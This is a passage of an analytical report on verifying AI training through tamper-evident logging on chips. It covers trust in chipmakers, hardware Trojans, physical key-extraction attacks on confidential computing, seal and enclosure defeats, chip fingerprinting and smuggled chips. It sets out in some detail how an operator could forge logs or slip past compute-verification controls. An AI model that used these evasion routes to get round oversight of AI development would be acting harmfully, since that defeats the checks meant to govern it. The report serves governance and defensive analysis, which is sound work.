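The inspection numbers are based on the assumption that a chip records its work correctly unless someone has tampered with it. Correct recording depends on circuits and firmware from the chip's designer and factory. If inspectors trust those companies, they only have to confirm that the right features are present and active. Otherwise their job is much harder, because the companies could have rigged the chip before the operator received it.

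### Seven requirements

Most of the features that Shavit's design needs are standard in a hardware security module, a component that specialises in storing keys and using them safely. Adding the serial number and seals that inspectors look for gives seven requirements:

- **A unique identity.** Without one, the operator could show the inspector a clean chip in place of one that took part in a prohibited run.
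- **A secret key that the owner cannot read.** An operator that knew the key could sign false log entries on any computer.
- **Secure boot.** Without it, the operator could load firmware that does not log.
- **Refusal of old firmware.** Otherwise the operator could reinstall a version that the maker signed before logging existed.
- **Protected storage.** If the operator's software could write to it, the operator could erase hashes or wind back the counter of entries.
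- **Firmware with enough access.** The firmware has to interrupt the chip's work, read its memory and use its main processor for hashing. Without the first two abilities there is no snapshot, and without the third each snapshot takes much longer.
- **Packaging that shows tampering.** Without it, an operator that opened the chip to reach the key might leave nothing for an inspector to find.

For an AI chip that cannot attest to its firmware, Shavit suggests permanently joining it to a CPU that can, and having the CPU run the logging. The inspector would then also have to check that nobody had separated the two. Baker and colleagues consider confidential computing helpful but optional, as long as the owner cannot disable or undermine secure boot unnoticed.

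### What NVIDIA's chips already have

NVIDIA publishes little about how its security features work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed those of the H100 by watching the traffic between the chip and its driver software and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. They found much of what a log would need:

| Requirement | What the H100 has | What logging needs |
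|---|---|---|
| Identity and secret key | Fuses hold a unique key that only one security processor can read | Assurance that nobody kept a copy of the key |
| Secure boot | The chip checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware | A promise from NVIDIA to sign only firmware that logs |
| Refusal of old firmware | Attestation reports identify the firmware version | Refusal, at start-up, of every version without logging |
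| Protected storage | Fuses hold the key, and a memory chip beside the processor can hold settings | Space that only the logging firmware can write to |
| Access to memory | Firmware can encrypt protected memory and copy it out when the driver asks | Copies at random moments, whether or not the driver asks |
| Tamper-evident packaging | Dense packaging makes it risky to open the chip | Signs of opening that an inspector can reliably recognise |

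The H100 signs attestation reports with a key that it derives from the secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware. Loading different firmware would produce a different key, which is useful for logging because it ties each signature to the firmware that was running.

However, NVIDIA designed these features to protect a cloud customer's data from the company that owns the machine. The customer asks for an attestation and can withhold the data if the protections are off. With logging, the operator is both the owner and the customer, so an operator that wanted to cheat could run its work with the protections off, and there would be no separate customer to object. The H100's confidential mode can be turned off at the next reset, whereas logging would have to be permanent. NVIDIA does have some experience with firmware that restricts a chip's owner. Shavit points out that the company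 once used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips.

Gu and colleagues also read all the control registers exposed to the host computer, about 4.2 million locations. In confidential mode, 1,042 of these still returned non-zero values. NVIDIA has not published what each one does, so an inspector could not rule out that some of them affect logging. They also found that an attacker who controlled the host could reorder, repeat or drop some of the commands that the driver sends to the chip. A logging function should therefore run entirely on the chip, without waiting for commands from the CPU.

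Newer NVIDIA chips extend the protections to larger systems. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Blackwell, the generation after the H100, encrypts the links between AI chips as well as the link to the CPU. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the next generation, Rubin, supports confidential computing across a whole rack. Attestation can reveal that software has changed, but it cannot stop someone from opening a chip. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential computing is not meant to withstand such physical attacks. NVIDIA's claim in its Rubin announcement that attestation ensures the system is "tamper-proof" is therefore too strong.

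An inspector would also have to trust more than one company. NVIDIA's confidential mode works only alongside a CPU with similar protections, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, and Gu and colleagues' test machine used AMD processors. Baker and colleagues list Google, Huawei and Graphcore as other AI chip makers that have built or announced their own versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of the existing products to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. The pilot shows that the features work when the parties cooperate, but a tamper-evident log would need much stronger guarantees.

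The security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended putting security functions in a separate, simple part of the chip, which Baker and colleagues thought NVIDIA's chips lacked. Gu and colleagues' findings suggest that the H100 comes closer to this design than Baker and colleagues thought, because it has a processor designed for confidential computing, and only that processor can read the identity key. But the same processor also decrypts incoming data, clears memory and helps submit work, so it is not especially simple.

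### Why a chip cannot vouch for itself

Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American data centre full of H100s. Each chip's certificate traces back to NVIDIA. NVIDIA also signed the firmware, and its servers supply the reference values for checking that firmware and the list of revoked certificates. If every check passes, the inspectors know that NVIDIA vouches for the chips, so they would be relying on an American company to report on an American operator. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei chips in China.

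Shavit acknowledges that a chipmaker and an operator might collude on firmware with a hidden way to turn off logging. Attestation would not expose this. It reports a hash of the firmware, and the hash would match the chipmaker's reference value because the chipmaker had approved the rigged version. An inspector would have to read the firmware to find the problem.

Even after reading the code, the inspector could not be sure that the chip was running it. In secure boot, each stage of firmware measures the next, but no earlier stage measures the first. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware might report the hash of legitimate firmware instead of its own. Firmware also depends on the circuits beneath it, and *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* describes hardware as the root of trust in a computer because all software runs on it.

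The secret key has a similar weakness. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots, explains that a valid signature does not show that the key belongs to the expected hardware. If the factory kept a copy of a chip's key, the operator could use it to sign a false log on an ordinary computer. The physical inspections that Shavit relies on would find nothing, because the chip itself would be undamaged.

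### Hidden circuits and false specifications

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit secretly added to a chip. On a logging chip, it might suppress snapshots after a secret signal or make their timing predictable to the operator. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of Trojans mainly in design and manufacturing.

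Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the threats from design through to production and the available defences. They conclude that no single technique provides sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues, who rely on that conclusion in arguing for monitoring that needs no jointly trusted chip, pick out three of the threats:

- **Malicious design blocks.** Chip designers license parts of their designs from other companies, and one of those parts may contain a Trojan.
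- **Dopant-level changes.** Dopants are the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. A factory can alter them and leave the chip's wiring exactly as the designer drew it.
- **Substituted chips.** Someone replaces the piece of silicon inside the package with a different one.

No software update can repair any of these once the chips are in use. How often anyone has tried them is less clear. *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* reproduces an abstract in which the researchers who developed the dopant-level attack noted that no hardware Trojans had been reported in practice. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful Trojan would go unreported, and few buyers have had as much at stake as two states with an AI agreement.

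A chipmaker could also help an operator by understating its chips' speed, which requires no hidden circuits. If the 100,000 chips in the example were twice as fast as the maker claimed, a 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 1,930 of them instead of 3,860. The usual 62 inspections a month would then catch the run 68 percent of the time instead of 90. The operator could also declare that a lawful job had taken all month when it had taken only half.

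Baker and colleagues suggest roughly verifying a new chip's speed by comparing it with familiar chips. For a precise answer, an inspector could scan the chip to work out how many operations it can perform per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

### Open designs

An inspector needs a trustworthy description of a chip's design before checking whether the chip departs from it. Open-source designs provide this for the root of trust, the most sensitive part of the chip. OpenTitan and Caliptra are two examples, and Caliptra is meant to be built into larger data-centre chips. Anyone can study such a design for weaknesses, and rival states could in principle agree on one.

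An open root of trust covers only a small part of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart think it may be difficult to design a high-performance processor that both sides trust, and note that there is limited precedent, such as OpenTitan. Baker and colleagues add that the open component could be a decoy. The inspector would need to confirm that it controls start-up and signing, and that no hidden component does the same job.

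Makers may resist publishing the rest of the design because it is valuable. They could instead disclose it confidentially, but the equipment that protected the secret would also need to be trustworthy. Baker and colleagues point out that thieves have reportedly taken much of the leading designs, so disclosure may harm makers less than it appears.

The system software needs the same scrutiny. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in a few years. Baker and colleagues see more promise in small hypervisors, programs that keep different software on one machine separate. Some have only tens of thousands of lines, which makes a thorough audit realistic. It might also be possible to formally verify software this small, which means proving mathematically that it does what its specification requires.

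### Taking chips apart

An inspector can check that the factory followed the design by taking apart a few chips, which destroys them. Semiconductor companies already do this to investigate faults and patent disputes. Technicians remove the chip's layers one at a time and image each with an electron microscope. The inspector can then check that the chip's layout matches the one the maker disclosed, and that the layout matches the maker's circuit diagram. Someone still has to examine the diagram itself for backdoors.

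The number of chips an inspector would have to destroy depends on how many the factory altered. A Trojan in the design would be in every chip, so one chip could be enough. If the factory altered only the 4,000 chips meant for the prohibited run, a random sample of 57 from the fleet of 100,000 would include at least one altered chip with 90 percent probability. At $30,000 each, the H100 price that Baker and colleagues use, those 57 chips would cost about $1.7 million, plus the cost of the microscope work, compared with $3 billion for the fleet. The inspector would have to pick the chips from the data centre, because the factory could supply unaltered ones.

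Speed is a bigger obstacle, because modern chips have up to 100 layers and features a few nanometres across. Baker and colleagues propose stripping each of many copies of the chip down to a different layer and imaging them all at once. This works well if a Trojan is in every chip, but if it is in only 4 percent of them, the inspector would need a sample of 57 for each layer. With 100 layers, that comes to 5,700 chips, or about $170 million. Scanning only the security module would be much cheaper, but would miss a circuit elsewhere on the chip that interfered with the log.

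X-ray scanning might eventually let inspectors check chips without destroying them. Puschner and colleagues, quoted in the forum thread *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, consider it more promising than slowly removing and imaging layers, and expect that it could cover all of a chip's metal layers. Dopant-level changes are not in the metal, so inspectors would need another way to look for them. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing layers from selected parts of a chip may reveal even very subtle Trojans.

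Other detection methods compare a chip's behaviour with what the inspector expects. *COVERT* (2026) notes that these methods usually require a chip known to be clean, access to the design, or changes to the design that make checking easier, and that an ordinary buyer has none of these. An inspector with treaty rights could demand access to the design or changes to it, but a chip known to be clean would be hard to get if the maker were the suspect.

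*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes a trade-off between how thorough a check is and how many chips it can cover. Its method looks for unusual patterns in a chip's power use, which is quick but less direct than inspecting the circuits. If it worked on something as complex as an AI chip, inspectors could use it to screen many chips and decide which to take apart.

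### Watching the factory and holding the keys

Inspectors could also oversee manufacturing or buy only from factories they trust. Buying from trusted factories is an option for equipment the inspector supplies, but it is less useful for the operator's own AI chips, because two rival states would both have to trust the same factory. Making chips domestically doesn't guarantee security either. One expert told Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that spies could also operate in a domestic plant, and another said there is little transparency about the security of licensed design blocks, wherever the plant is.

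Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose sabotage would do the most damage. Neutral organisations would do the verifying, and makers would share data in ways that protect their secrets. For logging, it would make sense to concentrate on the root of trust and the circuits that take snapshots. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* describes layered defences within a chip. Engineers analyse the design for suspicious circuits, block the signals that might activate any they missed, and monitor the running chip for harmful effects.

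Control of the signing keys needs a separate solution, because even an uncompromised chip will run whatever firmware its maker signs. Baker and colleagues propose revoking the maker's authority to approve firmware and giving it to the inspector. This would stop a maker from secretly signing a version without logging, but the inspector could then sign firmware that copied the operator's weights. Requiring both signatures would protect each side from the other, but it would also let either side block an urgent security fix.

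The two sides would also need reference values that did not come from the maker. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides jointly simulate a correct start-up in a protected environment and record the measurements. Inspectors could guard against firmware that misreports its own hash by scanning the memory that holds the first piece of start-up code, which is small.

Revoking the maker's signing authority does not stop anyone from using copies of the chips' own keys. The chips could perhaps generate new keys after delivery, with both sides watching. Even then, the keys would be secret only if the chip's random-number circuit produced truly unpredictable numbers, and checking that would again mean scanning the chips.

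### Signatures that must outlast codebreaking

All of this relies on digital signatures that nobody can forge. If mathematicians or an AI system found a way to break the signature scheme, an operator could use public information alone to sign its own firmware in the maker's name or write false log entries in the name of any chip. It would not have to open the chip's package, so tamper-evident seals and inspections for physical damage would not reveal the forgery.

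This risk became much more concrete in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They reported no immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

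A company can replace the cryptography in its software within months, but the code that checks a chip's first firmware signature is often in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacturing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reported the US National Security Agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take two to five years to design AI chips with stronger security and have them make up most of the computing stock, so the signature scheme would have to stay secure for that period as well as the chips' whole working life.

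The obvious answer is to build in post-quantum signatures from the start, but it is unclear which AI chips now in use could check them at start-up. Encrypting a data centre's network traffic with the new standards would not be enough, because a chip that uses them to exchange data can still accept firmware signed with an older scheme. An inspector would have to check the signature scheme at every link in the chain of trust, from the maker's root certificate and the start-up code to the key that signs the log.

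New schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production systems, but a chip designer who had chosen HAWK a year earlier would have had a serious problem. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the NSA wants operators of national security systems to be able to change algorithms as well as adopt quantum-resistant ones.

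That flexibility has a limit on a logging chip, because whatever approves a change of algorithm needs a signature of its own. One cautious option is to require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. Another is to use a hash-based scheme for the permanent start-up code. The security of such a scheme depends only on the hash function, which the log has to rely on anyway.

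Older logs could still be useful after a break, because a forged signature could not change hashes that the inspector had already collected or the operator had already anchored.

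## How well does secure hardware hold up against its own owner?

Even if nobody can forge a signature, the operator can try to tamper with the chips themselves. It has them in its own building for their whole working life, so it can take as long as it likes, and it can buy spares to practise on. A state can also use its own laboratories.

Most commercial security products protect the owner's property from outsiders, so they rarely have to withstand a hostile owner. Even with confidential computing, a customer has to trust the cloud company to keep the hardware physically intact. Rezabek (2026) explains that contracts and the possibility of legal action back up that trust in an ordinary cloud. Cloud companies also guard their buildings well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and round-the-clock surveillance at Google's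 data centres, but under a logging agreement the guards would work for the owner whose training is being checked.

### What an attack would gain, and what it would leave behind

An operator that wanted to falsify its log could attack any of four targets:

| Target | What the operator could fake | Possible traces | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Any entry in that chip's log, written on any computer | None, or damage from opening the chip | Examination of the chip; outside evidence that contradicts the log |
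| Firmware check | A normal-looking chip that in fact trained without logging | None, or changes to the circuit board | Too few snapshots; examination of the board |
| Memory contents | A snapshot of a permitted model during prohibited training | Usually none, once any added device is gone | A mismatch between the log and the declared training |
| Packaging | An untouched chip, to hide one of the other attacks | Broken or replaced seals | Examination of the seals; a physical fingerprint |

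Whether an attack leaves physical traces matters more than what it targets. Suppose the operator copies the signing keys of the 4,000 chips in the earlier example without leaving marks on the chips. The inspector can examine all 4,000 and find nothing wrong, and every forged entry will have a valid signature. If the operator has to cut into each chip to copy its key, the inspector can find the tampering by examining any one of them. The operator can't hide the damage by throwing chips away, because a missing chip counts as a failed inspection.

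Tamper-evident logging can therefore tolerate even fairly easy attacks if they leave marks on the chip, but a cheap attack that leaves no mark would defeat it.

### Stolen keys

Processors, at least those in ordinary computers and servers, have a poor public record of protecting signing keys. In 2019, researchers recovered keys within minutes, without opening the machine, from Intel's firmware TPM, a feature that stores keys and helps verify a computer's software. Intel fixed the flaw with an update.

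SGX, Intel's older form of confidential computing, had a longer series of failures. According to *SGX.fail*, researchers have demonstrated hardware attacks against nearly every technology of this kind, whoever made it. Some machines also kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed flaws in them.

Makers could repair many of the older flaws. Three attacks from autumn 2025 were worse because they exploited the way that server processors encrypt their memory, which no update can change:

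| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | About $50 | Defeated memory protection on Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV |
| WireTap | 30 September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a signing key from SGX in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted signing keys from Intel's newer TDX and secrets from AMD's latest protected machines |

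All three attacks require physical access to the server. WireTap mainly exposes secret data, while Battering RAM mainly lets an attacker alter it, according to researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025). For a log, WireTap would allow forged entries and Battering RAM would allow false memory contents.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their attack equipment from second-hand parts and judged the attack to be within a hobbyist's reach. They note that earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The machines they attacked were fully up to date and had passed Intel's own checks as trusted. With the stolen keys, they could sign reports that made unprotected software look protected.

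Chuang and colleagues also got past NVIDIA's checks. They presented an attestation from an AI chip in a different computer as if it came from their own, and ran AI workloads with no protection. NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on the CPU to confirm which AI chip is attached to it, and they had already defeated the CPU, so they did not need to take a key from an NVIDIA chip.

These attacks are a strong reason to keep both the snapshots and the signing on the AI chip. Shavit's fallback for older chips, which runs the logging on an attached CPU, would make the whole log depend on the kind of key that the attacks extract. Borrowed attestations are less dangerous if the inspector has a list of every chip and expects a separate log from each, because an attestation from one clean chip could not then cover a second chip as well.

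An AI chip is also harder to attack in this way. The three attacks work on memory modules that plug into a server's circuit board, whereas an H100's memory is inside the same package as its processor. NVIDIA chose this design for speed, but it means an attacker would probably have to open the package. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access and specialised laboratory equipment might still extract the keys from an AI chip. That would usually mean working on the bare silicon, one chip at a time, and this kind of attack is the most likely to leave physical damage.

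Attacks on server CPUs are much easier to repeat. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, while an article reproduced in security researcher Bruce Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts it at three minutes. If the 4,000 chips sat eight to a server, one team could attack all 500 servers in 25 to 125 hours and then remove its equipment. An inspector might notice that someone had handled the memory modules, but technicians routinely replace those.

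Asking the manufacturer for a key is the least conspicuous way to get one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the processors they sell, and that a government could legally compel them to hand over these keys. The paper calls this speculative.

### Corrupted memory

In 2026, researchers also demonstrated attacks that corrupt the memory of NVIDIA graphics cards using software alone. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a report on two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which give the attacker full control of the host computer. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping one bit in a card's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

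These attacks leave no physical trace, but they threaten logging less than that suggests. Their main benefit to an attacker is control of the host computer, which the operator already has. Randomly corrupting a snapshot would not help either, because the damaged shard would match no lawful training run. To cheat, the operator would have to precisely alter the logging firmware's own data, which is a different and probably harder task. In addition, GDDRHammer and GeForge targeted consumer and workstation cards, whose memory differs from that of data-centre chips like the H100.

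### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail on the day of its disclosure. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations.

NVIDIA's confidential computing is similarly not meant to withstand physical attacks. The company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that NVIDIA's root of trust and secure boot together ensure that a chip "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware", but an inspector cannot count on that if the owner attacks the chip physically.

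This is a reasonable position for companies whose customers rent machines in guarded buildings, but an inspector who relied on these products would be using them for a purpose their makers have explicitly excluded.

The remedies proposed so far are designed to show that a trustworthy party holds a machine. Chuang and colleagues describe checks on a machine's location and lists of processors known to be in secure places. Intel has proposed a system in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. These remedies do little for logging, since everyone already knows that the operator has the chips.

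The makers also cannot repair the processors they have sold. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the part of its current processors that encrypts memory. Baker and colleagues list "severe security challenges" among the main disadvantages of on-chip verification and warn that states may have to replace insecure AI chips.

### When the maker expects a hostile owner

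Games console makers have long guarded against the console's owner, because owners who can run unapproved software can also run pirated games. Phone makers have a similar reason to control what runs on their devices. Their experience is probably the best guide to how long a firmware check can last against an owner.

Some checks against unapproved software failed badly. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1 chip, which runs the Nintendo Switch console. In 2019, a similar flaw became public for iPhones released between 2011 and 2017. The companies could fix the flaws only in newer hardware. Both flaws let owners run unapproved software without opening the device, but a restart removed that software.

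An equivalent flaw in an AI chip would let a cheating operator train without logging, restart the chips, and show the inspector hardware with no sign of interference. A counter of unsigned operation might not help if the flaw also let the operator make it miscount. The inspector might then have to rely on the shortfall in snapshots, and even that would disappear if the operator could use the chips' keys to forge the missing entries.

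Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, did much better. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* reports that nobody broke its permanent start-up code until 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful attack. Twelve years is longer than most AI chips stay in service. According to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, the attack requires changes to the circuit board and does not work on the later One S and One X models. An inspector who opened the case would have a good chance of noticing those changes.

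This is encouraging, but the attackers were mostly hobbyists. Microsoft also gave owners an official way to run their own programs, which removed one reason to attack the console. A state trying to hide a training run would have more money and expertise, and a much stronger motive.

Jailbreaks, which let iPhone owners run software that Apple has not approved, used to follow new releases within weeks or months but have become rare for recent models. This suggests that a company can steadily get better at securing a device against its owner. However, firms that sell spyware and phone-unlocking tools to governments have continued to find ways in, and they keep their methods secret. The lack of public jailbreaks is therefore evidence that hobbyists struggle to break recent iPhones, but much weaker evidence that states do.

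Small chips that do nothing but security, such as those in bank cards and login keys, also have a better record than large processors. They run little software, so there is less to attack, but they still fail occasionally. In 2024, a researcher extracted a signing key from a YubiKey, a widely used login device, by opening it and using about €11,000 of equipment. The flaw in its security chip had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through many rounds of official certification. An inspector relying on that chip could not have known whether an operator had found the flaw before the researcher did.

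This record supports keeping the logging key in a separate, simple component. A state might still be able to extract the key, so the packaging has to make such an attack detectable.

### Seals

The simplest tamper-evident packaging is a seal. Defeating a seal means removing it and then putting it back, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without an inspector noticing. Roger Johnston's *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) summarises a Los Alamos National Laboratory team's 15 years of attempts to defeat seals.

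The team studied 244 seal designs in detail and defeated all of them with simple tools. The fastest attack on each design took a median of 43 seconds and $5 of tools and supplies. Thinking of the attack took a median of 12 minutes. At 43 seconds each, one practised person could defeat the seals on 4,000 chips in about 48 hours of work.

Expensive electronic seals were hardly any better than cheap mechanical ones. On average, each extra dollar in a seal's price added 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. The team had not found a seal that required a high-tech attack, even among those in nuclear use. An earlier paper, Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, had already reported the defeat of all 94 seals it covered.

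These studies may overstate the problem a little. Rigorous blind tests confirmed only 7 percent of the 393 attacks in the 2006 summary, and for 34 percent the team relied on its own judgement. The team also tested seals against the usual inspection procedures, which were often weak. The same group's presentation *Tamper Indicating Seals* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2006) describes defeating seals as "mostly about fooling people", unlike defeating locks or safes.

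Better-trained people should be harder to fool. Johnston reports that 60 percent of the attacks on seals had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, usually changes to how people install and inspect the seal. Another 27 percent had feasible but more difficult ones. Inspectors need to know how each type of seal fails and to practise on samples that someone has already attacked. Checking only that a sticker is in place and has the right number would be close to useless against a state.

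Johnston also sees a basic flaw in ordinary seals. They have to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to erase it or fit a fresh seal. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes of an alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal. The inspector stores a secret in the seal when installing it, and any tampering instantly erases the secret. The attacker then has no evidence to remove and would have to restore information that no longer exists.

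### Enclosures

A protective enclosure can apply the same principle to a whole chip or server. Sensors inside such a device look for signs of intrusion and trigger a response, typically wiping its keys, as Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*. Important certification standards already require this of hardware security modules. Ansari describes a proposal to put an AI chip and a separate security processor in an enclosure that permanently blows fuses if someone breaks in.

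Sensors need power, so an attacker might try to open the enclosure while the device is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a device that counters this by calculating its key from physical measurements of the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key. This could make inspecting logging chips much simpler, because a chip that could still sign would probably be in an intact enclosure. The design would not help if the operator had found a way to read the key from outside.

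However, AI chips are hard to enclose. An H100 can give off 700 watts of heat and needs very fast connections to neighbouring chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points out that cooling and cabling have to pass through the enclosure's wall, which makes it harder to seal.

Radio waves might reveal intrusions into a larger space, such as a whole server. In Shaygan Tabar and colleagues' experiment, a robot pushed a needle 0.3 millimetres thick through 250 holes in the lid of a desktop computer, while two antennas inside measured how each insertion changed the radio signal between them. The system detected every insertion and raised no false alarms when it used a very wide band of frequencies, but it missed 77 percent of insertions with a narrow band, which would more easily meet radio regulations.

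The case also contained a panel that can change how radio waves reflect inside it. The researchers had kept this panel at one setting. When they tried 50 random settings, the miss rate at the same narrow band ranged from 36 to 70 percent. The panel can also change settings unpredictably, so an attacker who had built a copy of the computer to rehearse on would not know what signal to imitate.

False alarms would be a serious problem in a large fleet. If one enclosure in 1,000 wiped its keys by mistake each year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 100 working chips a year, and each loss would look like a violation. Making the enclosures less sensitive would prevent some of these losses but let more real intrusions through.

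At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to build enclosures for AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite its website (Happel, 2026) as an example of this approach. According to a hiring notice posted by jonathan h, TamperSec's product prevents modifications to AI chips as small as a few nanometres. That is the company's own claim, and an inspector would want to see the enclosure survive attacks by a well-funded team with plenty of samples to destroy.

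### Physical fingerprints

An intact seal or enclosure does not prove that the right chip is inside. An operator could ruin a chip while extracting its key, then print the same serial number on a clean spare. A physical fingerprint could expose the swap.

Manufacturing always leaves tiny differences between chips of the same design. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) explains how a circuit can turn these differences into a response that only one chip gives. The chip does not store the response permanently, so no one can read it while the chip is off. Tee and Happel's method uses only software instead of a special circuit, so it could run on AI chips that are already in use.

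The program has the chip's processing units race repeatedly to update a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip and serves as the fingerprint. The inspector supplies a random number that changes the conditions of the race, so the operator cannot record one answer and replay it later.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 NVIDIA H200 chips, with two random numbers and ten runs for each. They used eight of the ten runs as a reference and checked whether the other two matched the right chip. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8 percent of the time, and they identified every chip correctly when they used the better match from two runs.

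These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a small sample. If honest chips failed to match 1.2 percent of the time, an inspector who examined the usual 62 chips would be slightly more likely than not to get at least one false alarm. Repeating the test would reduce false alarms, though a larger fleet would also contain more chips with similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, travel or change temperature, or whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to answer in its place.

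Tee and Happel want the reference fingerprints taken before the chips are sold. An inspector could still fingerprint chips already in data centres, but the operator would have had them for months or years by then. The inspector would know if someone replaced a chip later, but not what had happened to it before the fingerprinting.

*CPU-Auth* (2026) describes hardware fingerprints as cheaper and easier to deploy widely than dedicated security components, but inherently less secure. In logging, a fingerprint identifies the chip, while a protected key authenticates what the chip wrote. If an operator copied the key without damaging the chip and used it to sign a false log, the inspector would still find the right fingerprint, unbroken seals and valid signatures. To expose the false log, the inspector would need evidence that the operator could not produce with the key, such as a record of the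 chip's power use or network traffic. Because of this risk, the design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* never relies on fingerprints, seals or signing keys as the only defence.

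## What training could escape chips that all log honestly?

Even if every registered chip keeps a genuine and complete log and every signing key is still secret, an operator could train a prohibited model on chips that the inspector does not know about or that the rules exempt from logging. It could also divide the run into pieces that each look lawful. Or it might build a dangerous model with so little computing power that the rules do not apply.

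### Chips missing from the register

Smugglers already move AI chips on a large scale. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into the country in 2024 and 2025. The figure comes from an October 2026 interview about a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

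If each of those chips counts as one H100, training achieves 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, and all the chips work together, they could perform about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. That is almost the size of Grok 4's training run and 47 times the limit in the earlier example.

Counting each chip as an H100 probably underestimates the chips' combined computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers moved about 466,000 chips with the combined power of 660,000 H100s, since many were newer models. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Assuming that the chips work together greatly overstates what they could train, because they went to many different buyers. But one vendor described a single order of 2,000 chips, which alone could perform 10^25 FLOP in about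 145 days.

These numbers measure how much smuggling gets past export controls, which is not quite the same as how many chips an AI agreement would miss. The smugglers were hiding chips from American officials, and Epoch AI notes that selling the chips inside China is legal. Under an agreement, the Chinese government could declare these chips, though it could also leave some out.

Even a chipmaker can have trouble finding the chips it made. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes NVIDIA's audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips by November 2025. The audit could not find about 50,000 of them, enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in six days. NVIDIA later said that it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more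 warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

A country can also use chips located abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The renting is generally legal. An inspector who visited only Chinese data centres would miss the rented chips, so a register would have to cover other countries and record who uses each chip as well as who owns it.

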